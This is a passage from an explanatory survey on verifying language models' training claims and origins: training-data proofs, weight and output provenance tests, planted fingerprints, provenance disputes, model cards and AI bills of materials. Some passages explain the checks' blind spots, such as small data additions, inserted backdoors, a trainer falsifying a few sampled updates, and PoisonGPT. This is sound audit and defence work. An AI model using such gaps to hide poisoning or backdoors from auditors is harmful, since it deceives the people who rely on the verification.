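A developer might also train a model honestly but lie about the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a check for this case. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The order of the data and the starting weights depend on a digest of the whole dataset, so changing one document would change the order of all the others. This makes it hard to invent a false dataset that fits an existing set of checkpoints.

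The verifier then checks the claimed training data. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so if the developer claims to have used certain documents between checkpoints 8 and 9, the model should improve on those documents more than on others at checkpoint 9. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier repeats the training only for suspicious segments and perhaps a few random ones.

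The method detected several kinds of forged log, including logs that joined two training runs together and logs that listed data the developer had not used. It is much weaker at detecting data that the developer secretly added, because the verifier can't test documents they don't know about. A large addition can show up as an unusual jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues say their method would miss small additions and could not detect inserted backdoors. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) later tested the method and also found that it could not reliably detect added data.

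### Optimistic verifiable training

Srivastava and colleagues remove the hardware differences instead of tolerating them. Their method is called "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless someone has a reason to challenge it. If someone challenges it, an auditor repeats the entire training run, possibly on a different type of graphics processor.

The original trainer and the auditor both calculate at 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer of the model. Most differences caused by hardware are so small that rounding removes them. Occasionally a value is so close to the halfway point that one processor rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer keeps a log of rounding directions, and the auditor follows it in those close cases. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step.

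Both sides also store digests of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the final digests differ, the two sides compare digests at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons are enough to find the first one that doesn't match. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to decide who is right.

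The method gave identical weights every time across three types of NVIDIA processor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 18 to 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. A run of 100,000 steps would still produce about two terabytes of logs at that rate.

A dishonest trainer could try to manipulate the rounding log. If they knew which processor the auditor would use, they could choose between rounding up and down in each close case and keep whichever final model they liked best. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give the trainer little control, since every version would still come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis of the risk to future work.

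### Larger models and newer checks

The table compares the three methods with Training Witnesses, the newer system by Liu and Sharma.

| Method | What the trainer logs | What someone re-runs | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data order, data signatures and settings | The largest changes in each pass | Depends on how many intervals the verifier checks | ResNet-50, about 23 million weights |
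| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | Suspicious segments and some random ones | 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus any re-runs | Pythia, 1 billion weights |
| Optimistic verifiable training | Checkpoint digests and rounding directions | The whole run, after a challenge | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual training time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor | GPT-2, 117 million weights |
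| Training Witnesses | A short fingerprint of the weights and data at every update | About 1% of updates, during training | Up to 1.19 times the usual training time | A GPT-style model, 2 billion weights |

Training Witnesses re-runs the sampled updates on the trainer's own computers and produces a certificate that others can check with little computation. In tests it detected secretly added, removed or replaced data almost every time, at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the researchers spread the changes evenly through training. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a trainer who falsifies only ten updates has about a 90% chance of escaping detection, and would have to falsify 299 for the chance of detection to reach 95%. The practical version also depends on a deliberately scrambled program that signs the records, and Liu and Sharma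 assume that the trainer can't take it apart or imitate it.

Other recent systems address the weaknesses of proof-of-learning. *SciCheck* (2026) selects segments to check using random numbers that become known only after the trainer has committed to the log, so the trainer can't predict the selection. It still needs a tolerance for hardware differences, which the verifier sets by repeating parts of their own honest run. *OVIG* (2026) also divides training into intervals, which a committee can re-run on its own device.

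*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning models of commonly downloaded sizes, with 7 to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 steps it tested gave identical results when repeated. In one demonstration, a trainer falsified one of 20 units, and a random sample of three happened to include it. A sample of that size would catch a single false unit only 15% of the time.

All these methods need the trainer's cooperation, and most require the verifier to see data or checkpoints that companies usually keep private. Hardware attestation avoids some of that disclosure, but it has to be done during the original training run. Someone who downloads only the finished weights from a hub cannot replay the training. EleutherAI's Pythia models are an exception, because the group published their checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so Choi and colleagues could test their method on models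 they had not trained.

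## Testing a model's claimed origin from its weights and outputs

Someone who has only a model's weights can test its origin by comparing it with other models. This helps when a repository names the wrong base model or none, which can happen because the publisher fills in the base-model field on the model card. A company could fine-tune someone else's model and advertise the result as its own work.

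Some tests compare two models' weights or activations, the values that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Others compare only the models' answers or look for a secret mark that the developer planted. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls a test "white-box" if it needs a model's internal numbers and "black-box" if it needs only questions and answers. Anyone can run a white-box test on a model from a hub, but outsiders can't run one on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

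### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if their developers use the same data and code. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built statistical tests on this difference. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the tests may reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The tests rely on the order of the hidden units, the calculating elements in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason for unit 1 of one model to resemble unit 1 of an unrelated model, but it should still resemble unit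 1 of a fine-tuned copy.

The main test has four steps:

1. The tester takes the weights or activations of the same layer from both models.
2. A program pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that are most similar overall.
3. It measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using a rank correlation.
4. It converts the result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

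A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 possible pairings, so the units of two unrelated models would pair up in exactly the original order about once in 3.6 million cases. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a chance match even less likely. The tester rejects independence if the combined p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B, an open model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave all 69 extremely small p-values, typically below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. One of the 16 p-values for this pair was 0.027, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but chance alone could easily produce one such value in 16. A tester could set a far stricter threshold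 and still detect the related pairs.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for layers that pass their input through two matrices and multiply the results unit by unit. Reordering one matrix probably requires reordering the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches units between the two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the matches agree. It still detected a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with a wider one trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its results are not exact p-values, although they behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

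Neither test can tell whether a related model is the parent, the child, or another child of the same parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses the direction of descent within a model family. A family connection doesn't show that a model is safe. PoisonGPT, which stated a false fact about the Moon landing, would correctly pass as a close relative of GPT-J.

### Comparing outputs

A tester who can only send questions to a model can check whether its answers are unusually similar to those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) prompts models with random unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and compares only the next token (a word or piece of a word) each one produces. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they choose the same token.

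Unrelated models also agree fairly often. In one of the researchers' collections, the average pair of pre-trained models matched on 33% of prompts and the closest pair on 64%. The tester therefore needs control models that do similar work to the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the model under test.

Suppose a startup says it trained a model from scratch, and a tester suspects that it fine-tuned a laboratory's model. The tester sends 1,000 prompts to both models and to three controls. The startup's model matches the laboratory's on 620 prompts. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the startup's model agrees with the laboratory's no more often than with the control. The standard test statistic is:

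z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Here μ is the match rate with the laboratory's model, μᵢ is the rate with the control, p is the average of the two, and T is the number of prompts. If the control matches on 580 prompts, z is 0.04 divided by 0.0219, or about 1.83, and the p-value is 0.034.

| Control | Matches with the startup's model | p-value | Must be no higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0167 |
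| B | 400 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.025 |
| C | 580 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

The limits in the last column come from the Holm-Bonferroni method, which caps the overall risk of a chance finding at 5% across several tests. The smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05 divided by three, the next no higher than 0.05 divided by two, and the largest no higher than 0.05. All three pass, so under this test the startup's model counts as derived from the laboratory's.

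The test's result depends heavily on the closest control. If control C had matched on 590 prompts, the p-value would have been 0.085 and the test would not have found a connection. With 3,000 prompts and the same match rates of 62% and 59%, the p-value would fall to 0.009 and the test would again find a connection. But the extra prompts would show only that the three-point gap is real, and the gap might exist because the startup and the laboratory trained on much of the same public text.

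A false accusation here means publicly claiming that the startup copied a model when it did not. The 5% limit covers only chance differences in the match rates, so it is not the probability that an accused developer is innocent. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a positive result may lead to legal action, or cause a company to withdraw a model and retrain it from a different parent.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the connections it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true ones (its recall). Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts but fell with more, because the test began to detect similarities between models that were not parent and child.

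These figures may overstate how well the method works. Every model tested in the first collection was a fine-tuned version of one of ten candidates, so the test could name the wrong parent but could not wrongly assign a parent to an independently developed model. The second collection included independent models, but the researchers sometimes had to infer the true parent from names, descriptions or similar weights. No model in either collection had more than about 4 billion weights.

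Poor controls harmed the results far more than a shortage of prompts did. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. An ordinary chatbot is a poor control for a coding model because any two coding models will resemble each other more than they resemble the chatbot.

### Fingerprints that developers plant

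A developer can also prepare for such disputes by training a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe a version in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a random string and later prompts a suspect model with the first part of it. If the suspect model completes the string, the developer concludes that it came from the marked one. The chance of guessing eight random letters is about one in 209 billion, so a single correct reply is strong evidence. The developer needs only the secret string and a way to prompt the suspect model.

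Such a fingerprint is technically a backdoor with a harmless result. It is more useful to a developer enforcing a licence than to someone choosing a download, who doesn't know the secret. If the developer published the secret, a copier could train the model to stop giving the reply, and an impostor could train an unrelated model to give it.

### After fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation

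Comparing weights can reveal a model's origin even after extensive further training. Zhu and colleagues' tests still linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 after Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. Planted fingerprints are less certain to survive further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most, but not all, of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

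The same fingerprints remained detectable after quantization. Quantization should also have little effect on weight comparisons, because rounding the weights doesn't change the order of the units.

Merging blends the weights of two or more models, so the result can have several parents. Zhu and colleagues were able to identify the parts that one hybrid model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, shared with Mistral 7B, from which its developers had taken some layers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their refusal vectors, the patterns in their activations linked to declining a request. These stayed very similar after merging, quantization, fine-tuning and adding adapters. But the method can fail after changes that break a model's safeguards, so it is poorly suited to the many "uncensored" models on the hub.

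In distillation, the developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights. Zhu and colleagues' tests treat the two models as independent because they start from separate random numbers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes DistillTrace to detect distillation. It measures a suspected teacher's confidence in the new model's answers, then tests whether that confidence is unusually high compared with other models'. The tester needs questions like those used in the distillation, which an outsider may have to guess. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers objected to US claims that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled another company's model to make Kimi K3, saying there was no evidence.

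### Disputes over undisclosed base models

A dispute in South Korea shows how a similarity score can mislead. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of the values inside a model.

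Ko had used cosine similarity, which is almost always high for lists of positive numbers of similar magnitude. The lists (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, although one rises as the other falls. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, gives −1 for the same lists.

Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that LayerNorm weights look alike in most language models, and that Solar shared only 41% of its tokenizer's vocabulary with the other model. According to Digital Today, he also argued that because the disputed weights were about 0.0004% of the model, the remaining 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko had not compared the other weights.

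Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing before checking further. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then added the missing controls. In their most similar layers, Solar and GLM had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but so did GLM and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model. The Pearson correlation was about 0.01 for Solar and GLM, 0.02 for Phi and GLM, and 1.00 for GLM and INTELLECT-3, which is known to be fine-tuned from GLM. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone could not show whether Solar was derived from GLM. Upstage's training records were better evidence that it had trained Solar itself.

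An earlier accusation against Huawei had a less clear outcome. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, was not independent of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' attention weights, along with a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's code. Huawei's research laboratory replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said it had followed the relevant standards in using other developers' open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

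The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused code, but Huawei could still have trained its own weights. The correlation is more relevant to the weights' origin, but as the Solar case showed, a high score is weak evidence unless unrelated models score much lower. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

Users noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2, a new model from the American programming-tool company Cursor, and asked for an explanation. In March 2026, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a base model it had not disclosed. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson acknowledged the base was Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, but said it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names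 Kimi K2.5 and describes further training on a large dataset of mostly code.

Outsiders could not have compared the weights because Cursor doesn't publish them. An output test might have found the connection, but Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into the base model. Nikolić and colleagues warn that training this extensive can make a model's answers too different from its parent's for their test to work.

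## Model cards and the decisions that depend on them

A hospital that has confirmed where a model came from still needs to know what the model can do, where it fails and whether the licence allows clinical use. The usual place to look is the model card. A good card can change decisions such as which model to adopt and what to test first. But publishers write their own cards, usually nobody checks them, and there is little evidence that better cards lead to better choices.

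### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a document of one or two pages, similar to the datasheets that manufacturers publish for electronic components. The proposal was presented at a conference in January 2019.

Model cards were a response to failures that people discovered only after companies put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later helped show that computer vision systems had higher error rates for some groups, including darker-skinned women.

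The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them |
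| Evaluation data | The test datasets and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least a basic outline |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

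The main innovation was to ask for separate results for each group. In both sample cards, these results showed problems that an overall score would have hidden. One card covers a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version treated such words more evenly. The other card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

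Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so separate figures for women and for Black people would not have shown the problem.

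### The card on Hugging Face

Above the free text of a card on Hugging Face is a header, which publishers write in YAML, a simple format for structured data. Based on the fields in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a header might look like this:

```
license: apache-2.0
language: en
base_model: example-lab/base-27b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- example-lab/clinical-notes
```

The hub uses the header to display the licence, link to the datasets and let people search for models by task or base model. Publishers can also add a link to a newer version. This partly addresses a weakness of signatures, which stay valid on outdated releases, but only if the publisher fills in the field.

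Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends sections similar to those in the original proposal, but says that publishers can omit any of them or publish without a card. Of the 543,949 models collected for *PTMPicker* (2025), fewer than half had a card with any content.

The publisher usually writes the card's text, and some software libraries fill in parts of the header during upload. A language model can also write the card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) generated cards for 48 models from the models' repository files and research papers. Of these cards, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The research paper was by far the most useful input. All 48 models were popular and already had long cards written by people, so the method may work less well for an obscure model with no paper, the kind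 that would benefit most from a generated card.

### Choosing a model for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries from doctors' notes. The notes are confidential, so the model must run on the hospital's own servers. The table compares the model cards of two imaginary models that can run on those servers.

| Entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafts for a doctor to check | "Medical assistant" |
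| Score on a medical exam | 84% | 91% |
| Summaries that omit a drug | 6% (4% for adults, 24% for children) | Not reported |
| Training data | Named datasets, with exam questions removed | "A curated medical mix" |
| Base model | Named, with a commit hash | Blank |
| Safety testing | Tests for revealing patients' details, with results | Not reported |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | "other", with no link to the terms |

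#### Whether to adopt it

The hospital would choose Model B if it looked only at the exam scores. But if B's training data included the exam questions, its 91% score partly reflects memorisation. The hospital can't rule this out without knowing what the data contained. Even a fair exam score would not show that B can summarise notes without leaving something out.

Model A's publisher tested it on the task itself and reported separate error rates for adults (4%) and children (24%). If one patient in ten is a child, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%. A hospital that saw only the 6% might use A on the children's ward, where it would omit a drug from about one summary in four. With the separate figures, the hospital could use A for adults only.

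Despite the gaps in its card, B might omit fewer drugs than A, and a hospital without the staff to test B could reject the better model.

#### What to test before release

Suppose the staff have time to check 100 summaries by Model A. If they choose patients at random, only about ten will be children. They would expect two or three errors among those ten, with a 6% chance of finding none (0.76¹⁰). If they knew from the card that children were a weak point, they could check 100 children's summaries and expect about 24 errors. With Model B they would have to guess which patients to concentrate on.

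The base model matters because a fine-tuned model can inherit its faults. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards whose authors warned that their models might share the biases of BERT, the older language model they were built on. B's publisher left the base model blank, so the hospital can't look up that model's known problems.

It can be hard to decide how much of this history to put on a card. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) used a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It was fine-tuned from a smaller version of a general language model, and they found it unclear how much to include about those two earlier models.

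The hospital also needs to know which safety tests the publisher ran, so that it can repeat them on its own system and add any that are missing. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with guidelines on ethical AI. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but few covered security, safety or privacy measures. Earlier researchers had praised five of the ten, so even careful publishers can provide weak safety information. If the card doesn't mention privacy, the hospital might never test whether Model B reveals patients' details.

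#### Whether to fine-tune it

The hospital could try to correct Model A's weakness by fine-tuning it on children's notes. This is more likely to work if the original training data contained few such notes. If it contained many, the weakness may have another cause, and another few thousand notes may not help. The hospital also needs to know whether its test notes were in the original training data, because a model can do well on notes it has memorised.

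Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so the hospital should run the safety tests before and after. With Model B, it would have no published results to compare with its own, and it would have to work out which training settings and conversation format suit the unnamed base model.

#### Whether the licence permits the use

Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification, so Model A's stated licence is suitable. Model B's licence is listed as "other", which Hugging Face provides for custom licences. Publishers who choose it are supposed to give the licence's name and a link to its text. The hospital can't safely use Model B without reading those terms.

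The base model's licence may also restrict what people can do with models built from it. If the licence for B's unnamed base model banned medical use, B's publisher could not remove that ban by choosing a more permissive licence. The hospital might learn of the ban only after months of work.

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 of the hub's discussion threads about 38 popular models. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, more than any other topic, while bias and content moderation came up in only four. These counts are a poor guide to how much each problem matters. Someone who can't get permission to download a model notices immediately, but a hospital could spend months using a model that fails on children's notes before anyone complained.

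### Whether better cards change behaviour

A card can affect a decision only if someone reads it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on other people's recommendations. Once they found a model that was good enough, they tended to reuse it in later projects. The sample is small, and a hospital choosing a model for patients would have more reason to study the documentation.

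#### An experiment with 42 models

In an experiment run in November 2022 and published in 2024, Liang and colleagues selected 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week and 16 the next, then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload.

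Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a card, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its earlier average, which kept the largest models from dominating the result. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)

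In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, a negligible effect of −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for models with new cards, while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't easily explain why the batches differed. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced its result. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a detailed card can increase downloads, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

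More downloads would not necessarily mean better decisions either. If a new card showed that a model often omitted drugs from children's summaries, children's hospitals ought to stop downloading it, but the experiment would have counted the drop in downloads as a failure.

#### What popular models have in common

Other studies compare existing models without changing their cards. Using February 2026 data on 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues compared the most downloaded 10% with the least downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the less popular group. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

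The two groups overlapped a great deal. The largest difference Wu and colleagues found was in card length, but a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 65% of the time.

Longer cards may attract users, but there are other explanations. A well-known laboratory has staff to write documentation and many people waiting for its next release. A publisher may also improve a card after a model becomes popular and users start asking questions. Wu and colleagues did not control for a publisher's reputation beyond broad categories such as company or university, and they say their results don't establish cause and effect.

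#### Popularity and quality

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested whether more popular models perform better. They took the 500 most-downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and ran them on tweets, product reviews and financial news. The correlation between download rank and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. After they fine-tuned every model on the same kind of text, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.21.

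Someone who picks the most popular model therefore has little assurance of getting the best one. But the study doesn't show that the people who downloaded these models chose badly. One of its examples of a popular model with a poor score, "german-sentiment-bert", ranked 12th by downloads and 266th on the easier tweets, but the tweets were in English. People who downloaded it for German text may have chosen well.

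#### Cards that readers can try out

Crisan and colleagues studied how people read model cards. They interviewed ten experts and used their advice to build an interactive card that let readers enter their own sentences and see how the model performed on different kinds of text. They then tested it with analysts who use AI models at work but have no specialist training. In all, 30 people took part, describing their thoughts as they explored the cards.

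Several experts thought ordinary cards suited engineers better than other readers. One complained of jargon, and another said people without training might not know what questions to ask. Crisan and colleagues argue that warnings and hands-on examples can encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers test a model's limits before they trust it. The hospital, for example, could paste in an invented note about a child and see which drugs the summary leaves out.

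*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports preliminary findings from a pilot study in which researchers asked 23 practitioners about another redesigned card. Both studies collected readers' opinions and reactions. A more direct test would be to give two groups of hospital staff the same pair of models, one group with full cards and the other with sparse ones, and count the errors made by the models each group chose.

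### Unverified claims and ways to check them

The publisher of Model A could have made up the figures of 4% and 24%. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in their original proposal that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that any standard would soon prevent misleading results. Liang and colleagues note that cards, unlike scientific papers, don't go through peer review.

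Kadasi and colleagues report that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. These authors may not all have been dishonest, because a score can change with the test data, the wording of the questions and the software settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that users of well-known models also had trouble reproducing published scores. A card can also be accurate but attached to the wrong model, as when an attacker copied OpenAI's card to the fake Privacy Filter.

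#### Signed claims

A publisher who signs a whole repository also signs the card, so they can't easily deny later that they made its claims. This could help the hospital in a dispute, but the signature doesn't show that the card's figures are correct. Protected hardware, as in Laminator, can go further by linking a test score to the exact weights.

#### Tests by other people

Mitchell and colleagues recommended combining cards with outside audits and with testers who deliberately try to make a model fail. Hugging Face is developing a feature that brings some outside testing onto the model's page. Anyone can propose a score through a pull request, a suggested change to the repository's files. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists the labels that a score can carry:

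- **Verified:** the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing program.
- **Community:** someone submitted the score and the model's owner has not yet accepted it into the repository.
- **Leaderboard:** the score links to a ranking of models on the same test.
- **Source:** the score links to test logs or another outside source.

The "verified" label is the most useful against invented scores, because the publisher doesn't run the test alone. It doesn't show that the questions were absent from the model's training data, or that the test resembles the hospital's work. A model's owner can also close a proposed change or hide results on the model's page, according to a guide from Evaluation Cards, a project that collects test results from many sources. The hospital might therefore see only the good scores.

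#### Standard test reports

The Evaluation Cards project publishes test results in a common format so that readers can compare them across organisations. It rates the results on reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the project's paper, includes interview questions about what readers are trying to decide and what information they usually find missing. If the publishers of A and B both reported drug omissions in this format, the hospital could check whether they had used the same notes and counted errors in the same way.

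The project also has a "verified" mark, which differs in meaning from Hugging Face's. An organisation earns it by submitting results through its official Hugging Face account, according to Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark*. The mark confirms who supplied a score, so a laboratory could receive it for a score that nobody else had checked.

The hospital can also check Model A's claims itself. Based on the card, staff would expect about 24 of 100 children's summaries to omit a drug. If they review 100 and find 45 that do, they have good reason to doubt the card's other figures. They can't check Model B's description as a "medical assistant" in the same way, because it doesn't specify how often the model is right.

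## Bills of materials and how complete published documentation is

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists a model's components, data, licences and sources in a form that programs can process. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the libraries inside a program. A model card mainly describes what a model does and where it fails, for people who read about one model at a time. A hospital with one model can manage with the card, but a hospital with 60 applications, many from outside suppliers, needs records that a program can search all at once.

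### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX, one of two widely used formats for these bills, comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The standards body Ecma adopted version 1.7 in December 2025, which covers machine learning models as well as ordinary software (Ecma, 2025).

The Linux Foundation's SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group considered 103 fields and kept just over a third. Only eleven are compulsory, because the group wanted a list short enough for projects to adopt.

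| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, task, architecture, test scores, limitations and ethical risks, in an embedded model card | Version, subject area, training settings, test scores, energy use, limitations and safety |
| Data | A separate dataset entry, which the model's entry points to | A separate dataset entry with sources, collection methods, size, known biases and sensitive content |
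| Parent model | A list of "ancestors" inside the model's entry | A relationship that links the two models' entries |
| Licence | Optional | Two required for each model, one declared and one concluded |

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* uses an imaginary text-to-speech model as its example. The model's bill of materials lists the training dataset, an error rate of 3.2% on general English, and a warning that the model does much worse in other languages. It also lists the model's parent, which is version 0.9.0 of another model, and links to the parent's own bill. A program can follow such links back through several generations of models.

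The licence rule in SPDX's *AI* profile would help the hospital in the earlier example notice a licence conflict. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the bill's author believes applies after investigating. If a publisher chose Apache 2.0 for a model whose parent's licence bans medical use, the two entries could differ, which would give the hospital a reason to ask about the licence.

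According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often choose SPDX to track licences and provenance, and CycloneDX to find vulnerabilities. Both formats can record a model's parent, so the choice between them matters less than whether anyone fills in that field.

### Finding every system built on a compromised model

Suppose the hospital has a bill for each of its 60 applications, and researchers report a backdoor in one release of the laboratory's model with 27 billion weights. The security team could run three searches:

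1. It searches for the digests of the compromised weight files and finds three applications that use exact copies.
2. It searches the ancestors of every other model for that release and finds five more, including one that runs the hobbyist's GGUF file.
3. It lists the applications whose bills leave the parent model blank, and there are nine.

The first search would miss the GGUF file, because quantization changes the digest. The second finds it only if the records go back past the file's immediate parent, which is the company's legal model and not the laboratory's. The team can take eight applications offline at once. It still has to investigate the other nine, perhaps by comparing their weights with the laboratory's, because a blank field doesn't mean an application is safe.

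The same approach works for a poisoned dataset or a faulty library. After the Transformers flaw became public in June 2026, for example, an organisation with complete bills could have searched them for the affected versions. An ordinary software bill is enough for that search. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, therefore treats the AI entries as an addition to the software bill.

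In May 2026 the group published a list of 50 suggested elements, including digests of models and datasets, the model's lineage and the bill author's signature. The group warns that a bill alone doesn't provide enough protection, and that organisations need to connect it to security advisories and tools that look for vulnerabilities. For the digest element, the bill's author may record a digest of the weights alone, which would not cover a separate chat template.

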